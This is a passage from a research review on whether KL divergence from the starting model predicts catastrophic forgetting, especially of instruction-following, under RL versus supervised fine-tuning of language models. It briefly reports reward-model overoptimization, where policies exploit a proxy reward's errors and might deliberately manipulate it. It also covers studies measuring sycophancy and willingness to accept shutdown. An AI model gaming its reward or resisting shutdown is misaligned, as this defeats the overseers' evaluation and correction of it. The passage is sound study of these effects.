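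For a language model, the natural counterpart to the oracle labels is a set of correct responses sampled from the starting model. According to Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models on such a set did not substantially reduce forgetting, but drawing fresh responses at the start of each pass did. This may be because repeated training on a fixed sample pulls a model towards those particular responses and away from the distribution they came from.

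In the other experiment on the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues used distillation. They labeled data with a network already trained by reinforcement learning, then trained a second network to imitate those labels. The student matched its teacher on both parity and clothing, to within noise. If reinforcement learning protected old abilities through the path it takes during training, the student should have forgotten more, because it took a different path. The network's final distribution therefore seems to matter more than the path it took during training.

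### Isolating on-policy data

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain its smaller KL divergence. It trains on the model's own responses, and it lowers the probability of responses that score badly. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods to separate the effects of these differences, this time using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the chemistry questions.

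| | The model's own current responses | Fixed responses from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | 1–0 REINFORCE | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Correct and incorrect responses | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples from the current model and trains only on the correct responses. SimPO trains on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, raising the probability of the correct one relative to the incorrect one. Shenfeld and colleagues chose SimPO because simply lowering the probability of incorrect responses made training unstable.

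1–0 REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning. At the same chemistry accuracy, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, which used the model's own responses, had a much smaller KL and forgot less than the other two. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from on-policy data, and that this contradicts Lai and colleagues, whom they describe as crediting learning from negative examples.

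Wolfe describes that rival explanation differently: reinforcement learning scales its updates by the variance of the reward, which makes them gentler. The four-way comparison does not test this version, because 1–0 REINFORCE scales its updates in the same way. Let *p* be the chance that the model answers a prompt correctly, and let *g*<sub>c</sub> and *g*<sub>w</sub> be the average gradients of log-probability over its correct and wrong responses. The expected update is *p* *g*<sub>c</sub>. Since probabilities must always sum to one, *p* *g*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *p*) *g*<sub>w</sub> = 0, and therefore

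$$p\,g_c = p(1-p)\,(g_c-g_w)$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1. So even without explicit negative examples, the method moves probability away from wrong responses, and it barely updates on prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. The comparison is evidence against explicit negative examples as the cause, but scaling updates by this variance may still contribute to the benefit of on-policy training.

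The responses in the table's right-hand column are also both fixed in advance and written by other models, so a large KL there could come from either property. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the intermediate case, where a model keeps generating new responses but trains on slightly outdated ones.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, turned the finding into a training method. The method gives a model a worked demonstration and trains a copy without it to respond similarly, using text that the copy writes. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them with a demonstration in the prompt. With the demonstration, its output diverged from the unprompted model's by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats after supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The paper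 takes the smaller figure as a sign that the prompted model makes a good teacher. The prompted model has the same weights as the original, so a divergence of 0.68 nats need not involve any forgetting.

### From the small network to reinforcement learning on language models

In the textbook, Lambert gives the 0.96 figure as a result "across several training flavors of RL and SFT" without mentioning the image classifier experiment behind it. He also says that forgetting is directly proportional to KL, although the fitted curve was quadratic. Lambert's *Lecture 10* slides give the same number and call KL "a cheap forgetting predictor".

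Chen and colleagues describe the evidence more cautiously, noting that most of it comes from synthetic tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) understates the evidence by presenting the finding as one about a simple neural network and leaving out the language models. For anyone fine-tuning a language model, the relevant figure is 0.71.

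Even an *R*² of 0.71 may be weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the fit pools supervised and reinforcement-learning runs. If every setting in the sweep contributed one point, supervised runs would outnumber reinforcement-learning runs by eight to one. The curve could then reach an *R*² of 0.71 even if KL did not predict forgetting within either method, as long as the two methods' average forgetting differed by about five times the spread within each one.

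That extreme case is unlikely, because forgetting in the supervised runs ranged from mild to severe. A likelier problem is that the curve mostly describes supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning runs hardly forgot anything, so there was almost no variation in forgetting to relate to KL, and the paper gives no separate fit for them. A team cannot use this result to tell whether a GRPO run at 0.3 nats has lost more than one at 0.1.

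In mathematics, the supervised runs trained models to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning traces in a distinctive style. Adopting this style moves a model far from its starting point, and the longer responses may also make it follow instructions less well. KL and forgetting would then rise together because both come from imitating R1. In a reinforcement-learning run without a teacher, the same KL could come from quite different changes.

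### Instruction-following within the average

Shenfeld and colleagues combine the six benchmarks into one measure of retained ability without saying how, and they report no separate results for IFEval, even in the appendices. If the measure is a plain average, a 6-point fall on IFEval lowers it by only 1 point, and a 6-point rise on HumanEval would cancel that out.

The other benchmarks are also poor substitutes for IFEval. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, which evaluation software usually scores by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it could stop following word limits and still keep its scores on all three.

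Benchmark scores can make a format mismatch look like a lost ability, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, the model scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, at similar accuracy on the new task. This check is sensible for most abilities, but it can miss a loss of instruction-following, because producing the requested format is part of that ability. A model can represent Wikipedia text just as it did before and still stop giving three bullet points when asked for three.

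The language-model results also don't show when any loss occurs during training, because each point is a finished run with its own settings. The small network's points include checkpoints from the middle of training.

### The missing mechanism

Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a larger KL on a new task should damage old abilities. They suggest that new learning may interfere with the representations that old tasks rely on, or that the network may run short of capacity. Their convergence theorem does not help explain the damage, because it concerns only why reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point.

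Later papers offer partial explanations. The two-peak model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan accounts for forgetting under supervised fine-tuning, but it does not link the amount of forgetting to KL on the new task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) propose that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it preserves more of the attention heads that the original model relied on. They found this in a model whose KL was larger than that of its supervised counterpart.

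Without a known mechanism, it is hard to predict where the relationship will hold. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether it extends to the largest models and to more varied kinds of writing. The fitted curve also does not provide a safe KL limit for other models or tasks, because the experiments do not explain what sets its slope.

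## Tests of that finding on other models and tasks

Several groups have since measured divergence and forgetting together on other models and tasks. Most found, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, usually with a smaller divergence. But among supervised runs, a larger divergence often did not come with more forgetting. There is hardly any evidence on whether it does among reinforcement-learning runs.

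### Two model families and three target tasks

Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each run trained on one task: checkable IFEval-style instructions, MMLU questions, or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO, with β = 0.05, against two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. SFT imitated correct responses from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Self-SFT imitated the starting model's own correct responses. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the tasks that run did not train on, which also included a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests.

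For the smallest model in each family, they estimated forward KL from the starting model on 100 evaluation examples. Judging by their size, the values seem to be in nats per response. Each cell below gives the KL and then the drop in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
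| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting, and these 18 results give the same value, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variance in forgetting. GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop in all six combinations of model and task, which supports the original finding. The comparison between SFT and Self-SFT does not support it, because the method with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six combinations.

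Raw KL values aren't comparable across tasks. GRPO on Countdown moved the Llama model 70.6 nats from its base model, and its average on the other tasks rose slightly. Self-SFT on MMLU moved the Qwen model only 3.0 nats, but its average on the other tasks fell by 14 points. A limit of 50 nats would have stopped the Llama run but not the Qwen run. Response length may explain part of this, but the paper doesn't report lengths.

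Within a single target task, the correlation is higher, at 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, each calculated from six results. Without the GRPO runs, the correlation across the four supervised results is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.91 for MMLU, but about −0.2 for Countdown. The whole Countdown correlation therefore comes from the gap between GRPO and the two supervised methods. The MMLU correlation mostly reflects a difference between the models, since Llama diverged further and forgot more than Qwen.

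The forgetting measure also gives little information about instruction-following. When the target is MMLU or Countdown, the average covers five other tasks, including IFEval, so the 0.9-point drop in the average for Qwen trained on Countdown could come entirely from a 4.5-point drop on IFEval. When the target is IFEval, the average excludes it.

### Conversation quality and the KL penalty

Chen and colleagues also ran a separate test, AlpacaEval, on the two larger models. It compares a model's responses to general requests with GPT-4's, which comes closer to measuring what users want. The figures are win rates in percent.

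| Model | Before training | After SFT on IFEval, MMLU, Countdown | After GRPO on IFEval, MMLU, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.6 | 23.5, 11.6, 0.0 | 43.1, 41.2, 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.5 | 22.5, 19.9, 0.4 | 35.2, 36.0, 34.6 |

After supervised training on Countdown, the models almost never won a comparison, while GRPO lowered their win rate by at most 1.9 points. GRPO's results on IFEval are also much better than those of Pyatkin and colleagues, whose model lost 12 points on AlpacaEval 2 after reinforcement learning on checkable constraints. Rewarding constraints does not have to make general responses worse, although the two groups used different training settings and different versions of the benchmark. Chen and colleagues report KL values only for the two smaller models, so these win rates cannot be compared with KL divergence.

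They also repeated the GRPO runs without the KL penalty (β = 0). The balance between gains on the target task and losses on other tasks stayed similar, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. They attribute the small amount of forgetting in reinforcement learning mainly to on-policy data rather than to the penalty.

The exception deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Even with the penalty, the Llama models trained on IFEval had the two largest drops of any GRPO runs for which the paper gives figures, 3.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the smaller one. With REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, the larger model dropped 7.7 points on the same task. The other combinations showed almost no forgetting, so they were a weak test of whether the penalty reduces it. The published KL values all come from GRPO runs with the penalty or from supervised runs,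 so they don't show whether KL rose when the penalty was removed.

### Correlations with losses on IFEval

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* has the most direct test on instruction-following, as it reports the correlation for IFEval separately. None of its runs used reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted to teach instruction-tuned models new facts from documents, a task with no answer for a checker to score. They used KUP, a collection of 5,000 synthetic news passages that contradict what the models had learned, and BioASQ, a collection of 3,226 biomedical documents.

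One study measured the KL divergence per token between each trained model and its starting point on the training documents, then correlated it with drops in score on IFEval and on a set of hard mathematics problems. Each correlation coefficient comes from six runs that used different training methods.

| Model | Documents | KL and IFEval loss | KL and mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
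| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news passages, models that diverged further tended to lose more on IFEval. On the biomedical documents, they tended to lose less.

With only six runs, no coefficient in the table is distinguishable from zero on its own. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.51 to 0.93 for a correlation of +0.51, and about −0.94 to 0.47 for one of −0.55. The two negative IFEval results are still hard to reconcile with a strong positive relationship. Shenfeld and colleagues' *R*² of 0.71 for language models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, well above the interval for −0.55.

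Much of the negative sign may come from one training method, in which the starting model rephrased the documents in its own words before training on them. On the biomedical documents, this method caused the largest reported IFEval loss for both models, 9.5 points for Qwen and 10.0 for Llama. Training a model on text it wrote itself would normally move it relatively little, so these runs may have combined a small KL with a large loss. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't report the KL values.

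The same experiments suggest that a model loses more on the benchmarks where post-training had helped it most. Across seven benchmarks, the points a model had gained between pretraining and its instruction-tuned release correlated with the points it lost in fine-tuning at 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 in three models and at 0.56 in a fourth, Qwen3-8B. Llama's IFEval score, for example, had risen from 15.6 to 85.3 in post-training and fell by 17.1 points after fine-tuning on the news passages. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had not risen in post-training and fell by only 1.3 points.

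Fine-tuning therefore seems to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, and instruction-following is among the abilities that could decline most. A KL value measures how far the model has moved, but not whether it has moved towards that earlier behaviour. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses may not pull it back in this way, since those responses already reflect its instruction tuning.

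### Helpfulness at different sizes

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a more regular pattern with a broader measure. They first used GRPO to train a Mistral model and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to be safe, then fine-tuned each one on GSM8K's school mathematics for one or two passes over the data, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00006. Some runs updated all the weights, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

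Reward scores for safety and helpfulness both fell as KL per token from the starting model grew, but they fell less in the larger models. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model. Sabbaghi and colleagues used that value as the main limit in their later experiments.

Using 0.3 nats as a limit for GRPO on another task would be risky. The runs in the Sabbaghi plot all used one dataset, and their learning rates and passes over the data suggest that they were supervised. Li, Woo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO with a reward for correct mathematics. The model reached 1.01 nats per token, but they did not test whether it had become less helpful. Each point in the Sabbaghi plot is a separate finished run, so the drop near 0.3 does not show that a model would deteriorate suddenly when it passed that value during training.

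### Divergence on the old tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured it on both new and old tasks and found that divergence on the old tasks was a more consistent signal. They trained five pretrained Qwen models on mathematics and tracked accuracy on seven other benchmarks, including IFEval.

Besides SFT and GRPO, they used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's probability for each token. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' next-token predictions on fixed text. This is the average of each model's KL divergence from the mean of their two predicted distributions. It is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with divergences in hundredths of a nat.

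| Training | Divergence on mathematics | Divergence on other tasks | Change in accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.70 | 2.63 | −4.50 |
| GRPO | 4.06 | 0.34 | +0.23 |
| Distillation from the GRPO model | 4.22 | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 1.00 | −2.70 |
| Distillation from Qwen2.5-14B | 0.48 | 0.54 | −1.35 |

GRPO produced almost seven times as much KL divergence from the base model on mathematics as distillation from Qwen3-8B did, but only a third as much on the other tasks, where accuracy did not fall. Ranking the two runs by divergence on the training prompts would therefore have wrongly suggested that GRPO did more damage. Across all eight trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the loss of accuracy correlates at 0.44 with divergence on mathematics and at 0.92 with divergence on the other tasks.

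Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger pretrained teacher differs from the student in many ways unrelated to mathematics, and that the student picks up some of these differences through shared weights. This explanation would not apply to ordinary GRPO, which has no teacher. In the GRPO runs on the four models with printed figures, divergence on the other tasks was between 7% and 11% of divergence on mathematics. For GRPO alone, divergence on the training prompts may therefore still be a rough guide to divergence on other tasks. But accuracy on the other tasks rose in all four runs, so they cannot show whether divergence on those tasks predicts a loss.

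The study also started from pretrained models, so it did not test the loss of instruction-following acquired in post-training. It is still useful in practice because divergence on fixed prompts from the old tasks appears to be more informative than divergence on the training prompts. Measuring it also requires no new responses, so it takes less compute than running IFEval at every checkpoint.

### Less forgetting at an equal or larger distance

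In some experiments, models moved about equally far but forgot very different amounts. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured the distance between models' responses by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples without using the models' probabilities. A model given deliberately harsh supervised training and one distilled from a harshly trained teacher had almost identical distances (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the first retained 83% of its earlier performance and the second 95%. A model given a short reinforcement-learning run had a slightly larger distance, 0.01098, and forgot almost nothing. The researchers had expected distance to explain forgetting, but concluded that it did not in their small experiment. They did not use KL, so their result is a warning about scalar measures of distance in general.

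Rojas Nunez and colleagues found the opposite of what *RL's Razor* predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model used in the original language experiments, on science questions and measured forward KL on retained tasks, including IFEval. The reinforcement-learning model had a larger KL than the supervised one but kept more of its earlier abilities.

Their explanation concerns attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. They altered chemistry questions, for example by swapping the answer options. They then searched for a small set of heads whose signals, when copied from the altered question, made the model give the altered answer. They ran this search separately on the original model and on each trained one. The supervised model's set contained 52% of the heads in the original model's set, and the reinforcement-learning model's contained 68%.

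Chance alone would produce much of this overlap, because the original set had 297 heads, about half of all the heads in the model. A random set as large as the supervised model's would contain 46% of the original heads, and one as large as the reinforcement-learning model's would contain 51%. The reinforcement-learning model is clearly above chance, but the supervised model is barely above it. The heads also come from chemistry questions, which resemble the new task, so keeping them does not directly explain why a model still respects a word limit.

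The KL values are hard to compare because the paper is inconsistent about where reinforcement learning started. According to the method section, it started from the supervised model, so its larger KL includes the earlier supervised stage. If so, reinforcement learning moved the model further from the original while restoring some of what it had lost, which would be a clear counterexample to the finding. However, a plot of head retention shows both runs starting from the intact original model. For now, this is an unexplained exception in one model, and its size is unknown because the paper reports neither the KL values nor the benchmark scores.

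### On-policy training that still forgets

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) examined whether training on a model's own responses is enough to prevent forgetting. It compared GRPO without a KL penalty to self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which resembles the self-distillation method in the previous section. In SDPO, the teacher is a copy of the model that is given extra information, such as a correct solution. Researchers train the student to match the teacher at every token of the student's own responses.

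Their theory explains why this could move a model further than necessary. For a given success rate, let *Q* be the policy closest to the starting model *P*₀ in reverse KL. It keeps the relative probabilities of the correct responses, and those of the wrong ones, unchanged. Any other policy *P* with the same success rate satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

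The last term is the extra divergence from favoring some correct responses over others. In Dymetman's five-response example, a model that always gives the first correct response has a divergence of 2.30 nats, and this term accounts for 1.61 of them. A teacher that is given one particular solution is likely to favor some correct responses in this way.

Wang and colleagues then assume that a larger KL causes more forgetting and derive that SDPO should forget more. Their experiments do not test this assumption, because they measure changes in the weights and in numerical representations of the responses instead of KL. They do show that SDPO can forget more than GRPO. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, SDPO with a fixed teacher raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. Accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 74.5% with SDPO and to 80.8% with GRPO.

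The difference grew when training covered mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO ended at 9.9% on tool use, down from 48.9% before training. A version whose teacher changed along with the student collapsed after the third task. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. SDPO also changed the weights and responses more than GRPO did, which is consistent with a link between the size of those changes and forgetting. However, SDPO used ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many prompts per step, so these settings may account for some of the forgetting.

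After SDPO, scores mostly improved both on benchmarks very similar to the training task and on very different ones. The largest losses were on tasks in between, such as graduate-level science questions after training on mathematics. A single measure of distance on the training task, such as one KL value for a run, cannot show which kinds of task a model has become worse at. The benchmarks did not include instruction-following, so its place on this scale of similarity is unknown.

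Other papers rely on the link between KL and forgetting but add little evidence for it. *GFT* (2026) compares methods using average KL on the training data as a stand-in for forgetting. SFT had the largest KL and also lost the most performance on separate benchmarks, but this is again a comparison between methods.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *TMS* that drift measures reliably predict forgetting. They introduce a measure of the divergence between the model and its training labels, estimated from the loss on held-out examples. In their supervised run on mathematics, this loss fell until step 1,000 and then rose. Accuracy on a separate set of science questions dropped from 66.9% to 52.3% by step 1,000 and ended at 45.2%, so two-thirds of the drop happened while the measure that was meant to predict it was still improving.

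### Why a pooled correlation says little about GRPO runs

The correlations from Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all combine results from reinforcement learning with results from other methods. As with the original fit, a high correlation across methods might not help a team that has already chosen GRPO tell which of its runs has lost more instruction-following ability.

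The statistical problem is called range restriction. Height predicts weight well across a whole school, but much less well among pupils whose heights are within a centimetre of each other. The relationship has not changed, but there is too little variation in height for it to stand out from everything else that affects weight. If *r* is the correlation in the full data and *u* is the standard deviation of the predictor in the narrow group divided by that in the full data, the expected correlation in the narrow group is

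$$r_{\text{narrow}}=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

This assumes that the same straight line fits all the runs, with the same scatter around it. In Chen and colleagues' results, the standard deviation of KL is about 400 nats across all 18 runs and 28 nats across the six GRPO runs, so *u* is 0.07. A pooled correlation of 0.52 then implies an expected correlation of only 0.04 among the GRPO runs. Even a pooled correlation of 0.84 would shrink to 0.15 if *u* were 0.1.

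Across the six GRPO runs, KL divergence and the drop in scores on other tasks have a correlation of −0.65, largely because the run with the highest KL was the only one whose scores on other tasks improved. This is no reason to think that divergence protects a model, because the correlation's 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 0.34 and the six runs mix two models and three target tasks.

Forgetting varied even less than KL did. The GRPO drops ranged from −0.6 to 1.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On a benchmark of 2,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.6. Averaging five such differences reduces this to about 0.7. Sampling noise alone could therefore produce nearly all the variation in forgetting between these runs, in which case KL could predict almost none of it.

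So the evidence neither supports nor rules out using KL to rank GRPO runs. Settling the question would take runs with a much wider range of forgetting, all from the same instruction-tuned model and on the same task. Researchers could vary the learning rate and the length of training until some runs lowered IFEval scores by ten points or more. They could also choose a less familiar task, since in a simulation by Chen and colleagues even reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did. About 30 such runs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

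## Gradual change: measurements taken during training

To tell whether instruction-following declines gradually or suddenly, one must measure it several times during a training run. An early set of measurements, from 2022, tracked the overall quality of a model's responses to instructions, which is broader than instruction-following.

### Runs with a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained models at OpenAI in the same setting as InstructGPT. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, and then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to score well on a proxy. Most runs had no KL penalty.

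As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

Here *R* is the gain in gold score over the starting policy π<sub>init</sub>, *d* is the square root of the reverse KL, and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. (The original notation is α and β, but that β is not the KL coefficient.) *a* hardly depends on the size of the proxy, while *b* controls how quickly returns diminish and shrinks as the proxy gets larger. The formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails very close to the start.

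The curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where its derivative is zero, and then declines slowly. At twice the peak's KL, the policy has lost 8% of its gain, and at four times the peak's KL it has lost 39%. It falls back to its starting quality at 7.4 times the peak's KL. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The curve therefore has much the same shape when plotted against training time.

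The KL at the peak was almost the same for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but it changed with the proxy and the method. Best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, peaked at a much smaller KL than reinforcement learning did. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare methods, and note that a small but well-aimed change could greatly alter a model's behaviour with little increase in KL. They also thought that policies capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy might show abrupt changes that break the trend.

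*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later applied the same formula to methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the square root from the assumption that the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, a policy with divergence *K* can raise its average reward by at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for every positive *t*. Choosing the *t* that minimizes this bound gives a limit of σ√(2*K*). The average reward can therefore rise by at most two standard deviations at a divergence of two nats, and by at most four at eight nats.

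The preference data sets a second limit. If there are *M* comparisons and a share *p* of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, no policy can gain more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)), however far it moves from the base model. If *p* is 1%, 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7 nats of useful divergence. Beyond that, the data offers no further gain, and the policy may start exploiting the proxy's errors. The two limits explain the rise and a plateau, but not the fall.

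Aouad and colleagues checked the second limit by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log *M*, with an *R*² of 0.992 for their smallest proxy, although plain log *M* fit almost as well, at 0.990. They used best-of-*n* sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they have not shown that the same limit applies to reinforcement learning.

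A recent set of preference-training runs has the same rise and fall. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO for five epochs (passes over the prompts). Their reward model rates responses on three dimensions of preference instead of one. The table shows percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's bias towards long responses. The untrained model scores about 22.6%.

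| Reward model | Drift controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

With the controller off, quality peaked after two epochs and then fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in each later epoch. With it on, quality stayed within about a point of its peak.

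The controller responds to a number called drift. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the reward model rates them on its three dimensions. Dividing the variance of the ratings on each dimension by the total variance gives three shares that sum to one. Drift is the KL divergence of the current shares from the shares at the start of training. If the shares begin at one third each and become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, drift is 0.15. Because drift compares shares rather than policies, a policy could move far from its reference model without changing it.

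When drift exceeds 0.2, the controller gives less weight to the dominant dimension and raises the KL coefficient. That threshold looks too high for an early warning. In the uncontrolled run with the larger reward model, drift was 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, when the win rate had already dropped by 3 points, and in the run with the smaller reward model it was 0.18. Neither value would have triggered the controller, yet the controlled runs were almost 4 points ahead by then. Drift may have spiked between the reported measurements, but Umer and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

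In all these runs, the policy had a learned reward model or preference data to exploit, which at least partly explains the lost quality. The runs show that quality can decline smoothly, but they can't be used to predict what happens when a program checks the answers.

### Runs with a checked answer

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tracked IFEval and many other measures during training with checkable rewards. They trained four instruction-tuned models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) on competition mathematics and, separately, on programming problems, by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.005. The measures covered 15 dimensions of behaviour, including instruction-following, refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts), toxicity and willingness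 to accept shutdown.

Each method has 60 results, one for each combination of the four models and 15 dimensions, and each result is an average over the two training tasks. Elcock and colleagues counted a result as unchanged if a statistical test placed the change within 5 points of zero.

| | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, in points | 1.53 | 4.96 |
| Unchanged | 47 | 32 |
| Changed | 3 | 18 |
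| Undetermined | 10 | 10 |

The changes under supervised fine-tuning ranged from −26 to +18 points, and almost as many were improvements as declines. The three changes under GRPO were all in Llama-3.1-8B, which became better at refusing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but hallucinated more.

None of the four models had a confirmed change in IFEval score after GRPO, which rules out a large loss but not a small one. With 541 prompts and scores near 70%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The average absolute change of 1.53 points is also partly noise, because sampling error alone would make it positive.

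At checkpoints during training, most measures stayed close to their starting values under GRPO. Under supervised fine-tuning, they generally moved further away as training went on, though at different rates, and a few recovered. Sycophancy, for instance, got worse early in one run and then partly recovered. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics, its IFEval score fell from 7.4 points below baseline at the first checkpoint to 11.8 points below at the last.

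This supervised run shows the clearest gradual decline in IFEval in the study, but more than 60% of the loss had already happened by the first checkpoint, so the measurements cannot show whether that part was gradual. The remaining loss of 4.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors and comes from a single run. Elcock and colleagues conclude that stopping supervised training early is unlikely to prevent this kind of damage, since much of it can appear by the time the model has learned the task.

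The settings may help explain why GRPO did so little harm. Elcock and colleagues trained for 150 steps on mathematics and 200 on programming, and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Fu and colleagues saw compliance clearly improve only with their shortest limit, 1,000 tokens, but Elcock and colleagues did not vary theirs. They also did not report how far the policies diverged from their starting points, so their flat curves could reflect either a small KL or a large but harmless one.

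### A penalty on supervised training, and changes inside the network

Elcock and colleagues also added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of the two 3-billion-parameter models and tried three values of the coefficient β. They counted each benchmark's component scores separately, which gave 112 results per setting.

| β | Average size of change, in points | Unchanged | Changed | Undetermined |
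|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 33 | 32 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 30 | 33 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 35 | 27 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 46 | 13 | 53 |

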